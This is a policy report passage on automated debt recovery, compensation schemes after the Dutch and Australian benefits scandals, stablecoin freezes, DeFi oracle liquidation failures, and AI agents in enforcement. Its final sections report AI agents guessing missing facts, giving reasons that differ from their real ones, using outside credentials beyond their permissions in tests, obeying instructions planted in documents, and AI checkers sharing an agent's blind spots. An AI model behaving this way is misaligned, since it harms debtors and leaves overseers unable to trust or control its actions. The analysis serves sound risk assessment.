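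Officials finished nearly all the detailed assessments by the end of 2025, according to the government's progress letter, published by 1848.nl as *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work is on claims for further damage, and parents can choose how to make them. They can list their losses on a government website and expect an offer in about a month, or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which then sets an amount. Four out of five parents choose the foundation, although it takes about three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Moinat (2026) put the wait before SGH starts on a claim at 180 days in a parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

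In September 2026 SGH was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. That implies a backlog of roughly 10,000 cases, which would take until mid-2029 to clear at the current pace. The minister responsible is Sandra Palmen, the legal adviser whose managers set aside her 2017 memo recommending compensation. The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. An earlier estimate, in a DutchNews.nl headline, was €14 billion. The budget also covers costs such as clearing parents' debts, so it doesn't show what the average parent received.

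### Paying quickly or checking first

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without good reason. It relied on seven people close to the operation and on internal emails and memos. According to NL Times's summary, the government had treated these parents as victims because the tax office had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that let them respond. The office's records showed that it had sent many of them this letter. Officials warned about this from the start, but the ministers in charge did not allow the records to be used.

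The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said it could not give a reliable figure without reassessing every file, and that many people had assumed at the time that the letter records were incomplete. There was some reason to believe parents over the files, because the tax office admits it often lost or mishandled what parents sent in. A government audit confirmed the records' accuracy only in 2026. A letter in the records doesn't prove that the parent received it or that the all-or-nothing rule spared them, so some of the 20,000 may have had a good claim on other grounds.

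Still, the government could have tested the records in 2021 by comparing a few hundred of them with the parents' own papers.

The savings from checking claims before paying depend on how many would fail. If 20 in every 44 recipients were ineligible, skipping the check cost about €13,600 per claim. If only one in 20 were ineligible, it cost €1,500. A four-hour check costs a few hundred euros of an official's time, so it would have saved money either way, provided it caught most of the ineligible claims. But checking 44,000 files at that rate takes about 110 person-years. With 110 officials, some families would have waited a year for money they urgently needed.

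Even by NRC's figures, slightly more than half of the 44,000 were victims. If turning away a real victim is at least as bad as paying a non-victim, paying all of them was therefore better than paying none. But the government had other options, such as paying €5,000 immediately and the rest after a check.

Paying 20,000 people €30,000 each costs €600 million, about a twentieth of the budget. The effect on other parents may have been worse. Everyone who received the flat payment could also have a detailed assessment by a personal case officer, so doubtful claims took up time that real victims needed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that, according to NRC's sources, the mistaken payments delayed help for real victims. It also reports that the ministry won't ask for the money back.

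A flat payment saves the most time when it settles most claims and only people with large losses go on to an individual assessment. But the Dutch scheme promised everyone both a flat payment and an individual assessment.

### The jobseekers' second scheme

DEWR, Australia's employment department, was careful but slow in dealing with the 964 jobseekers whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. It stopped the cancellations in July 2024, announced this in February 2025 and first contacted the people affected on 5 June 2025. By December, 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of A$1,445, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

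DEWR paid only people who, in its view, would have kept their payments if an officer had considered their circumstances properly. It left the other 313 to send in more information, and 54 did. The Ombudsman found this unfair, since it made jobseekers reconstruct events from up to three years earlier because of DEWR's own mistake. The first letter didn't tell them when the cancellation had happened.

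A second scheme covers the much larger number of people whose payments DEWR's software cancelled too early under the four-week rule, from December 2020 to the end of 2025. It also covers some people who had refused or left a job. DEWR began inviting people to claim in October 2026, the same month it resumed four-week cancellations. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets easier rules for claimants than the first scheme did. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, and other losses up to A$250 need little evidence. DEWR aims to decide claims within 90 days. It won't compensate people for stress or humiliation unless these are part of a recognised injury.

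People still have to apply for compensation because, DEWR says, many of those whose payments stopped had found work and lost nothing. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR promises not to make applicants repeat information it already holds. The Antipoverty Centre reports that welfare groups want full back-pay for everyone affected.

The budget suggests that DEWR expects to pay only a small minority of those affected. The whole reform has been allocated A$44 million, most of it for staff. Even if all of it went to payments, it would cover about 30,000 people at the first scheme's average of A$1,445, roughly a tenth of Economic Justice Australia's estimate of those affected.

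### What money did not repair

A refund doesn't undo what happened to people while they were without the money. In Michigan, people described going bankrupt, or losing a job offer after a background check turned up the fraud finding. There seems to be no reliable count of either. A bankruptcy can stay on an American credit report for ten years, so one from 2014 could still have been visible when the settlement cheques went out in 2024. The settlement paid substantially more to people who had suffered a "traumatic life event" because of the accusation.

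In the Netherlands, NL Times links the repayment demands to divorces and to children being taken into care. Money trouble can contribute to both, but child protection services also become involved with families in difficulty for other reasons, and the article doesn't give the number of removals the demands caused. Courts have begun to recognise harm to children more generally. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), describes a ruling published on 25 November 2026 that held the Dutch state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

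Families have also linked deaths to the debts. In the petition *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, the mother of Jarrad Madgwick writes that he received a debt notice on 30 May 2019 and took his own life within hours. The government waived the debt on 4 June, after she reported his death. She says it later used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action. This is a family's account, not an official finding. Carney also counts some suicides among Robodebt's harms, without giving a number.

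The evidence about the jobseekers is weaker. *Government not confident in legality of income support system* (2025), by the welfare body ACOSS, highlights ten people who died after DEWR unlawfully cancelled their payments. Some deaths would be expected among roughly 1,000 adults over more than two years, especially since many were ill or homeless. The figure therefore doesn't show that losing the payment caused any of these deaths, but it is a good reason to investigate each one.

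### What an agency needs before launch

An agency needs a named official with the means and authority to stop the system without asking the ministers who have budgeted for the savings. DEWR has something close to this. Its secretary, Duggan, wrote that paused penalties would resume only "once I am satisfied" that the decisions and software would comply with the law.

A stop has to cover collection and letters as well as new decisions. Australia's first pause on automated cancellations, in July 2024, applied to one section of the law, so the software went on cancelling payments under another until 24 September, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports. In February 2025, Services Australia still sent a jobseeker a letter threatening the paused cancellation. In Michigan, the court order to stop collecting on unreviewed fraud findings came 17 months after the agency had stopped making them automatically.

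The official should also have a deadline, say two weeks, to respond when government lawyers warn that a system may be unlawful. If the official misses it, the system should pause automatically. Robodebt continued for eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's opinion. Pausing debt collection costs little, because the agency can still collect valid debts later. A check like HMRC's is more expensive to pause, because money paid to someone who has emigrated may be hard to recover. The official could stop only the suspensions and let staff keep asking for evidence.

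The agency also needs records that let it find and reverse each decision. For every case it should keep the data it used, the version of the rule or model, the name of any official involved, each sum it collected and everyone it told about the debt, such as an employer or a collection firm. It needs to know whom it told because a refund doesn't correct a fraud finding that another organisation has copied. Robodebt's refunds were relatively simple because one rule had caused the errors. With a learned model, the agency may have to run old cases through a corrected version to find the mistakes, which it can do only if it has kept the original data.

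During the pilot, the agency can test all this by picking 100 decisions at random and reversing them completely, including the entries in other organisations' files. If staff can't do this, they won't be able to reverse decisions on a much larger scale.

The agency should return what it took without waiting for people to apply. In early 2026 Centrelink owed refunds to nearly 44,000 people and had paid 338 of them an average of A$8,579 each. Some of the others had died without knowing they were owed money, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*.

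Automatic refunds will also benefit some people who really did owe money, as Robodebt's probably did. The agency has to accept this because its method was invalid, but it can make a new claim if it later finds proper evidence of an overpayment. The Dutch experience doesn't count against automatic refunds, because an agency's accounts show how much it took from each person, while €30,000 was a guess at the harm. People should have to apply only for losses that the agency has no record of, such as a late fee or a lost tenancy.

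Outdated bank details are an obstacle to repayment. The UK's DWP can already use credit reference data to find a debtor's account, and a law that allows this for collecting debts could also allow it for refunds.

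## Payment systems that enforce rules automatically

Every collection method described so far needs an organisation, such as an employer or a bank, to carry out an order. A payment system can instead contain the rule, so that money moves or stops as soon as the rule's conditions are met. No government seems to collect debts this way yet, but blockchain lending has worked like this for years. Its programs have sometimes seized borrowers' property because of bad data, and the people who run them have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

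### Conditions on a payment and conditions on money

A *programmable payment* is one that software triggers, blocks or reverses when set conditions are met. *The promise and peril of programmable payments* (Acheson, 2025) points out that direct debits already fit this description. The payer authorises a collector once, and the bank then pays each bill without asking again. Banks can also reverse the payment, because they handle both sides of it and can take the money back from the collector. European rules let consumers reclaim an authorised direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason.

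*Programmable money* has restrictions in its own code, which might limit what it can buy, who can hold it or how long it lasts. Acheson calls this a radically new concept, though governments have used cards to similar effect. Between 2016 and 2023, Australia put most of some people's income support on a debit card that did not work for alcohol or gambling.

A condition on a payment affects only that payment, while a condition on the money itself applies wherever the money goes. This matters to anyone accused of owing money. If an agency paid benefits in tokens that it could cancel, it could recover an overpayment without finding the person's employer or bank account.

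Central banks differ on whether to allow such restrictions. According to Acheson, China has handed out digital yuan that expired if not spent by a certain date, and Russia has said it will be able to stop particular people or organisations from using its digital rouble. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a digital euro rules out programmable money but allows conditional payments. The proposal is not yet law, but the European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026) reports that its members voted on 9 July to open talks with the Council, which represents national governments. The UK government and the Bank of England said in 2024 that they would not program a digital pound if they introduced one. Vaughn's *The GENIUS Act Deadline Is 8 Days Away* (2026) reports that a US ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency took effect in July 2026.

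### Holding, checking and freezing money

Most of the new systems run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes a *smart contract* as a program on a blockchain that can hold its own balance. Users call its functions, and it sends money to other addresses according to the rules in its code. Nobody, including the author, can alter the code after launch, although many contracts include settings that an operator can change.

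See and Tan (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, built a demonstration of a conditional payment. They work for Singapore's central bank and its media regulator but wrote in a personal capacity. The payment goes through these steps:

1. The buyer, in this case an AI agent, signs an authorisation for a set sum.
2. A smart contract checks the payment against sanctions rules and a limit above which buyers must show where their money came from.
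3. The check returns pass, fail or pending. If the payment passes, the money moves at once.
4. If the result is pending, no money moves. The software can propose paying the part below the limit and locking the rest in a holding contract.
5. The buyer supplies the missing evidence, and the software releases the rest.

Robodebt had no equivalent of "pending", since the department billed people who did not answer. But applying the Singapore design to debts could repeat that mistake, because the buyer's money stays locked until the buyer provides proof.

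A contract that holds disputed money also needs a rule for what happens if no evidence arrives. If it returns the money to the person after, say, 60 days, the agency has the burden of proof, whereas if it pays the agency, the person has to disprove the debt. A programmer could set this rule in one line of code that few people outside the agency would read.

A *stablecoin* is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The company that issues it holds reserves to back it. The token is a smart contract with a table of addresses and balances, and each payment changes two entries in the table. The largest dollar stablecoins also have a function that lets the issuer freeze an address:

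1. The issuer receives an order, or its own checks pick out an address.
2. Someone with the issuer's key instructs the contract to add the address to a blocked list.
3. Usually within seconds, transfers to and from that address start to fail. The holder can see the balance but cannot spend it.
4. The issuer can later take the address off the list, or it can *burn* the tokens, which removes them from circulation permanently.

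Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen". This is true of a currency like bitcoin, which has no issuer, but not of these stablecoins. For the holder, a freeze works much like HMRC's child benefit suspensions.

### What American law requires of issuers

The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows companies to issue payment stablecoins only if they have the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and do comply. A lawful order is a final order from a court or authorised federal agency that requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or block the transfer of tokens. It must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal as the law provides. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) explains that American exchanges may offer foreign stablecoins only if their issuers also comply with lawful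 orders.

This definition leaves the decision to a court or agency, where a person can look at the evidence. But it does not require anyone to tell the holder before the freeze, and the holder may be able to appeal only afterwards. It also does not mention crime. An order to collect a federal debt might qualify if another law let the agency issue one, but the courts would have to decide.

The Act also requires issuers to be able to "block, freeze, and reject" transactions that break federal or state law, and this requirement does not mention an order. An issuer may therefore have to judge for itself which transactions are illegal, and if it handles a large volume of payments, it would probably use screening software.

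The Treasury has proposed extending the duty beyond the issuer's own customers, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). FindKnowDo's *OFAC and FinCEN Issue Proposal to Implement AML/CFT in the GENIUS Act* gives the example of transfers between third parties that use the issuer's contract. An issuer could then block a person's access to stablecoins sent by a friend, even if that person has no account with the issuer.

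The law has not yet taken effect. It will do so on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules if that is earlier, according to the law firm Chapman's *GENIUS Act Rulemaking and Reporting Tracker* (2026). The main bank regulator, the OCC, issued its rule in October, too late to bring the date forward. That rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

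Stablecoin issuers and others already block a lot of property. Between January 2015 and November 2025, the Treasury's sanctions office received about 5,800 stablecoin-related reports of blocked property, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the mistaken blocks.

### How a program sells a borrower's collateral

Evidence about mistakes is much better for blockchain lending. A borrower locks up cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, and a smart contract checks its value using an *oracle*, a feed that supplies prices to the contract. The lending system Aave calculates a number called the health factor:

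health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

When the health factor falls below 1, anyone can repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral, plus a bonus. This is a *liquidation*. Bots compete to do it, so it often happens within seconds, and nobody writes to the borrower first. Speed matters because the lenders usually don't know who the borrower is and can't sue, so they lose money if the collateral becomes worth less than the loan. Borrowers also accept this rule when they take out the loan, whereas people on benefits never agreed to Robodebt.

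Suppose a borrower has locked up 100 wstETH, a token that represents interest-earning ether (ETH). One wstETH is worth about 1.229 ETH, the borrower owes 115 ETH, and the threshold is 95%. A faulty price feed now values each wstETH at only 1.1939 ETH.

| | Correct rate (1.229) | Faulty rate (1.1939) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 100 wstETH | 122.9 ETH | 119.4 ETH |
| 95% of that value | 116.8 ETH | 113.4 ETH |
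| Debt | 115 ETH | 115 ETH |
| Health factor | 1.015 | 0.986 |

The loan is safe at the correct rate. At the faulty rate, a bot can repay half the debt, 57.5 ETH, and take collateral valued at 1% more. The bot receives 48.6 wstETH, which is actually worth 59.8 ETH, so the borrower loses about 2.3 ETH. Roughly three quarters of the loss comes from the wrong price, and the rest is the bot's bonus.

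### Two wrong prices

The rates in this example come from a real failure on 10 March 2026. Aave's official *Post-Mortem* describes how a feature meant to protect lenders caused it. To stop attackers from inflating the price of collateral and borrowing against it, Aave caps how fast the wstETH rate can rise. The cap is a stored reference rate plus an allowance for growth since the reference date.

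Nobody had updated the stored rate, 1.1572, for over a year. An automated program tried to raise it to the correct figure, 1.2282, but another safeguard limits each increase to 3% every three days, so the rate rose only to 1.1919. The program still recorded the date for the full increase. Aave used the resulting cap, 1.1939, as the price, which was about 2.85% below the market rate.

Bots liquidated 10,938 wstETH, worth about US$26 million, from 34 accounts. The change took effect within one block, according to Rekt's *Aave*, and Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. In a reply on Aave's forum, LlamaRisk (2026), a risk group that Aave partly funds, wrote that it noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes. It also found that the update was the program's first. No independent reviewer had to approve it. Testing the update on a copy of the live system would have caught the mistake,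 as would comparing the new cap with the current rate.

In *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the company that ran the program, defended the system's two-year record, and promised to add the missing check. It was wary of a suggestion to pause liquidations automatically whenever a price fell in an unusual way, because the cap sometimes has to push the price down to reject a manipulated price. That concern is fair, but it doesn't apply to checking a change before it takes effect.

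The borrowers lost about 512 ETH, or roughly US$1 million, an average of about US$29,000 per account. Applying the worked example to all the collateral sold gives a loss of about 384 ETH from the wrong price alone, close to the 383 ETH that TokenLogic (2026) counted in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*.

The day after the failure, TokenLogic, a contractor to Aave, proposed refunding everyone in full. Aave could not reverse the sales, but it got some of the money back by asking for it, including about 42 ETH that one trader agreed to return after negotiation. It recovered about 197 ETH in total, or 38% of the refund bill, and the proposal left its treasury to pay the remaining 317 ETH. A commenter backed the refunds but wanted the contractor responsible for the failure to repay the treasury, arguing that contractors would otherwise have no financial reason to test their work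 properly.

Moonwell, a smaller lending system, had a worse failure in February 2026. It valued a token called cbETH at just over a dollar instead of about US$2,200, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The system had probably used the token's exchange rate with ether without multiplying it by ether's price in dollars. A bot could therefore repay about a dollar of debt and take a token worth US$2,200.

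Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that a monitoring firm spotted the error in four minutes and cut new borrowing of the token to almost nothing. But liquidations continued, because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. The Cryptonomist (2026) put the losses at about US$2.68 million across 181 borrowers. Moonwell proposed paying about US$310,000 up front, less than 12% of the total, and the rest over 12 months from future revenue. Borrowers who had done nothing wrong would have to wait up to a year for full repayment, which depended on Moonwell earning enough.

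The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the error to code that an AI model co-wrote. But whoever approved the code could have noticed that a price was wrong by a factor of about 2,000.

In May 2026, Aave also used its voting process to deliberately change the price of another token so that its program would seize an attacker's collateral, as The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) describes. Few people would sympathise with the attacker, but anyone who controls the data behind an automatic rule can decide whom it is enforced against without changing the rule.

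### Notice before payment, or refunds afterwards

Suppose an agency applies one faulty rule to 50,000 people, 20,000 of whom owe nothing. If 30% of those 20,000 object, the agency receives 6,000 justified objections. Who loses money depends on when the objections arrive and how the agency handles them.

| Method | Pay though they owe nothing | Get the money back | Still out of pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
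| 28 days' notice, and the agency stops the rule | 0 | None needed | 0 |
| 28 days' notice, and the agency drops only the contested cases | 14,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Instant debit, refund on request | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Final transfer, refund if the recipient agrees | 20,000 | 0 to 6,000 | 14,000 to 20,000 |

Notice protects everyone only if the agency treats objections as evidence that the rule may be wrong. If it cancels only the contested debts, as the Australian department did after losing tribunal cases, 14,000 people still pay money they don't owe. The same number would under instant debit, but with notice the 6,000 people who object never go without the money.

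The agency would have little excuse for missing the pattern. If the rule were wrong in only 1% of cases, the agency would receive about 150 justified objections, not 6,000. If 10% of the 30,000 people who do owe money also objected, it would receive 9,000 objections in total, and about 67 of every 100 it checked at random would be justified. A few days of checking would reveal the fault while the money was still in people's accounts.

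One advantage of instant debit is that people notice missing money more often than they read letters. If 60% of the 20,000 wrongly charged people claimed refunds, 8,000 would remain out of pocket, fewer than if the system gave notice and dropped only the contested cases. But all 20,000 would have gone without the money for a time, and someone with no savings might have missed a rent payment.

When transfers are final, the payment system can't take the money back from the recipient. If a public agency holds the money, a law can require it to pay refunds. In Aave's case, the money had gone to bots, so most of the proposed refunds had to come from the treasury.

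### The case for automatic payments

Automatic systems also have features that would have helped people in every scandal described here, the most useful being an exact record of what each person lost. TokenLogic had added up the Aave losses by the next day, while Australia's employment department took about 11 months to contact the jobseekers whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. But an exact payment record doesn't show whether the person owed the money.

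Refunds could also be automatic. If a contract held collected money for three months before passing it to the agency, an official who found the rule faulty during that time could return the money to all 20,000 people with one instruction, including the 14,000 who had never objected. Robodebt's refunds also reached people who had not complained, but far more slowly.

The code could also limit how fast an agency collects. At 500 cases a week, the faulty rule would wrongly charge 200 people in the first week. About 60 of them would object, enough to prompt a check before the second week. The software could also pause automatically once the share of successful objections passed a limit. Managers can abandon a written policy under pressure to meet a savings target, but if the limit is in public code, outsiders can see when someone raises it.

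Limits can also cause harm. Aave's 3% limit contributed to its failure, and Moonwell's five-day delay kept a wrong price in use after people had spotted it. An agency should therefore require a delay before collection starts or speeds up, but let an official stop it immediately. It should also test its limits together, since each of Aave's safeguards made sense on its own.

These safeguards don't strictly require a blockchain. HMRC capped its restarted checks without one, and banks already refund direct debits. Ordinary banks could also apply a holding period and a weekly limit to Britain's planned automatic deductions from bank accounts, the closest example described here to a programmable public debt scheme.

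## Letting AI agents take enforcement actions

An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as databases, email or a payment system, to carry out a task over several steps. Aave's lending program can only compare a price with a threshold, but an agent could read someone's file, ask their employer for payslips, calculate a debt, write to the person, consider the reply and order a deduction from their bank account. No public agency seems to have given an agent that whole job, but software already does parts of it.

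| Step | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Learned models that sort files for staff |
| Reading the evidence | An experimental assistant for court staff |
| Deciding that a debt exists | Staff or fixed rules, as far as agencies have disclosed |
| Contacting the person | AI phone callers, at a private lender since at least 2021 |
| Agreeing terms | Language models that negotiate in simulations |
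| Ordering the payment | Agents that buy small online services |

### What Services Australia has tried

In early 2025, officials at Services Australia told senators about two machine-learning trials, according to the technology magazine Information Age. One model predicted which possible debts in a backlog would turn out not to be debts, an outcome estimated at about 7% of determinations. Managers gave those files to new staff because they were among the easiest to resolve. The other model looked for signs of fraud, such as identity theft, in disaster relief claims, and staff examined the claims it flagged. The chief executive, David Hazlehurst, said the agency was "a long, long way" from deploying anything and had no current plans to let AI decide entitlements.

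Sorting the backlog is a fairly safe use of a model. If the model wrongly predicts that there is no debt, a junior officer opens a harder file than expected, and nobody loses money. The welfare advocate Tom Studans was glad that staff kept the final decision, but asked which characteristics the model relied on. Dutch officials could not determine this for their own risk scores.

Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says that the agency does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decisions. The agency kept this wording when it revised the statement in May 2026. But the promise of a human decision covers only AI, so it doesn't apply to software that cancels a payment under a fixed rule. The agency's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* page says that its trials don't use live customer data. This seems inconsistent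 with officials' account of staff working through the files the model had sorted, unless the page describes only later trials.

### Reading a debt file

The best evidence on how well AI reads debt files comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In debt collection cases, creditors ask the court for up to 30,000 *default judgments* a year, which are rulings against debtors who have not responded. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, or roughly 2,000 hours a year, little more than one full-time job.

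*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. It found that 4% should have failed, for example because the debt was too old, and 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment. Another 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

They also built an assistant for the court's staff:

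1. Software turns the scanned papers into text and finds the pages relevant to one legal requirement, such as the date of the last payment.
2. A language model picks out quotations and tables that bear on it.
3. Software searches for each passage in the original papers and discards any it cannot find.
4. The model uses the remaining passages to recommend whether the requirement is satisfied, and cites them.
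5. A person checks the citations and decides.

In an experiment, 66 law students reviewed real cases, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, average accuracy on each requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and reviews took 26% less time. Students with the assistant caught 94% of the claims that asked for too much money, compared with 61% for students working alone, although there were only 18 such claims. The assistant did not help students find cases where the creditor had failed to prove that it owned the debt. Both groups caught half of those, but there were only six.

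Everything in these files came from the creditor, so an assistant that read them perfectly could still approve a claim against someone who had already paid and never saw the court papers. The assistant would, however, have been useful for testing Robodebt. If it had been asked whether each file contained evidence of income in every fortnight, it would have flagged nearly every debt calculated by averaging income.

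Agents also weaken the main financial reason for skipping checks, which is the cost of the officers who do them. If agents can request payslips and compare them with the file, an agency can afford to check every case. It could also use the savings to pursue ten times as many people, and the scandals suggest that an agency with a savings target will be tempted to do so.

### Talking to people

Australian officers learned much of what they needed to know about jobseekers by talking to them, and an AI agent could in principle talk to everyone.

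*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about US$42). AI called half of these borrowers for the first five days before people took over, while people called the other half from the start.

By the fifth day, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of its overdue balances than the comparison group. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but had barely narrowed further a year later. Borrowers called by AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments. Debts under 300 yuan stayed with AI permanently, and after a year the repayment gap between debts just below and just above that threshold was about 5 points.

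These callers date from around 2021 and were far less capable than current models, so the result is weak evidence of how much money an agent would collect now. It also measures only repayment, and a caller who is good at getting people to pay may also get money from people who owe nothing. For a benefits agency, it may matter more that the AI calls were 31 seconds shorter on average and varied less in length, because an explanation that clears someone, such as a hospital stay or an employer who reported the wrong dates, is often long and unusual.

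Some debtors might tell an AI agent about illness or money trouble that they would hide from an officer. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people mind less when a machine rather than a person sees them do something wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for people with benefit debts.

An algorithm can also help by choosing which debtors to call, without speaking to them. Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, reproduces the abstract of a Dutch field experiment that tested this. The algorithm achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than human officers choosing whom to call, partly by using collectors' written notes.

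Newer language models have negotiated debts mainly in simulations, such as the one in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), which used synthetic debt figures. *EmoDebt* (2025) cites earlier research that found the models concede more than human negotiators do. This leniency could give the best terms to the people who argue hardest.

### Proving who authorised a payment

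Companies are building protocols, or shared technical rules, that let AI agents pay for things. The most widely used is x402. Under x402, an agent's software requests a service from a website, and the website replies with a price. The software sends back a signed authorisation, and an intermediary checks it and records the payment on a blockchain.

AP2, a protocol led by Google, focuses on proving that the agent had permission. The user signs digital "mandates" that record the instructions and limits given to the agent and, later, the approval of a specific purchase. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an analysis by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues from the law firm Fenwick, notes that no court or regulator has yet tested this kind of record.

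A mandate records the payer's consent, which a debtor usually hasn't given. For enforcement, the equivalent would be a record, signed by a named official, that identifies the debt, the evidence, the maximum amount and an expiry date. A bank could refuse any order without one. The record would identify who approved the collection but wouldn't prove that the person owed the money.

Agent payments are still small. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted 138 million payments on Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses, but most of them probably involved no agent. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM, found US$52.7 million in x402 payments across three blockchains since May 2025, averaging about 26 cents each. Removing self-payments and other suspicious flows cut that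 total by about half. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder appeared to come from agents, which move roughly US$5,000 to US$11,000 a month. Hodge's test may miss agents that repeatedly pay a single service, because they look like ordinary scripts.

Visa, using a different method, puts adjusted x402 volume at about US$15.0 million. A newer protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo handled about US$25,000 in its first few weeks in 2026. These systems have barely had to deal with disputes over purchases yet, let alone over debts.

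### How an agent goes wrong

An agent may guess when it lacks a fact. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026, some leading models guessed on half or more of the questions they could not answer correctly, while the most cautious did so on about one in 25. The tests used factual questions rather than debt files, but disputed debts usually involve missing facts. Robodebt's averaging was also a guess, but anyone could read the formula. An agent may instead write a fluent paragraph about a person's likely working pattern, which may be harder to recognise as a guess.

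The reasons an AI agent gives for an action may not be its real ones. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research that found a language model's explanation does not necessarily match how it reached its answer, so their assistant quotes the file instead. The reviewer can check that a quotation is in the file, but must still look for passages the model left out.

An agent can also go beyond its permissions. When Anthropic tested its newest model in November 2026 in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used outside files or credentials in about 3% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model. These rates don't apply to ordinary office work, because such tests give models unusual opportunities to break the rules. In debt recovery, though, even one case could do harm, for example if an agent's bank order failed and it used another department's login to find a second account.

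People can manipulate agents too. See and Tan warn that text planted in a document or tool can lead an agent to reveal information or take actions its user never intended. An agent that handles debts must read documents from debtors, employers and strangers. A payslip could contain a hidden instruction to close the case, and a dishonest employer's letter could contain one to pursue a former worker.

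An agency would probably run thousands of copies of the same model. Human officers make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice one. If a model misreads the rule on when someone earned their wages, as Australian officials did for 16 years, every copy will probably misread it. But a shared mistake is easier to find afterwards, as long as the agency breaks its results down by type of case.

### Checking one agent with another

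An obvious response is to have another AI check the agent's work. Suppose an agent wrongly orders recovery in 5% of cases:

errors left = agent's error rate × share of errors that the checker misses

| Checker | Share of errors missed | Errors left | Wrong decisions per 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 5% | 1,000 |
| Makes different mistakes | A fifth | 1% | 200 |
| Shares the agent's blind spots | Four fifths | 4% | 800 |

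In both of the lower rows, the agency could truthfully say that a second AI had checked every decision. But the checker that shares the agent's blind spots prevents only a fifth of the harm. Adding a third AI that missed four fifths of the remaining errors would still leave an error rate of 3.2%.

Using another company's model as the checker should help somewhat, but the two models may have learned from similar data, and many blind spots come from gaps in the case file. If nobody has obtained the payslips, neither AI can compare them with the debt. A checker is more likely to make different mistakes from the agent if it can collect new evidence, for example by asking the employer for records the agent never saw.

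An agency can find out which row it is in by having officers establish the facts in 400 randomly chosen approved decisions. It would expect to find about four errors if 1% of decisions were wrong and about 16 if 4% were, a difference large enough to tell the two rates apart in most samples. At four hours a case, the test would take one officer about a year, or 20 officers about two and a half weeks.

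### Marino and Juels's warning

Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts gives AI agents ways to cause harm that they would not have with ordinary money. Their argument starts from four properties of blockchains. No bank or government can easily block a transaction, nobody can undo one, addresses do not reveal their owners, and contracts let strangers trade without trusting each other. From these they derive three dangers:

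- **Autonomy:** people may be unable to prevent or reverse what an agent does.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to trace the harm to the agent, or even notice it.
- **Automaticity:** an agent can recruit collaborators more easily because a contract guarantees their payment.

The paper's main example is an agent told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. It launches a pyramid scheme, which keeps attracting victims because nobody can remove the smart contract behind it.

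The debt scandals partly undercut the claim about autonomy. Robodebt ran on ordinary payment systems, and ministers could have stopped it at any time but did not. Still, the aftermath would have been much worse if the collections had been irreversible. Australia could refund the money it had taken, whereas Aave could not reverse its program's sales.

Anonymity is a poor explanation for the scandals because people knew which agency was demanding the money. They needed to know why, which a public ledger of payments would not have shown.

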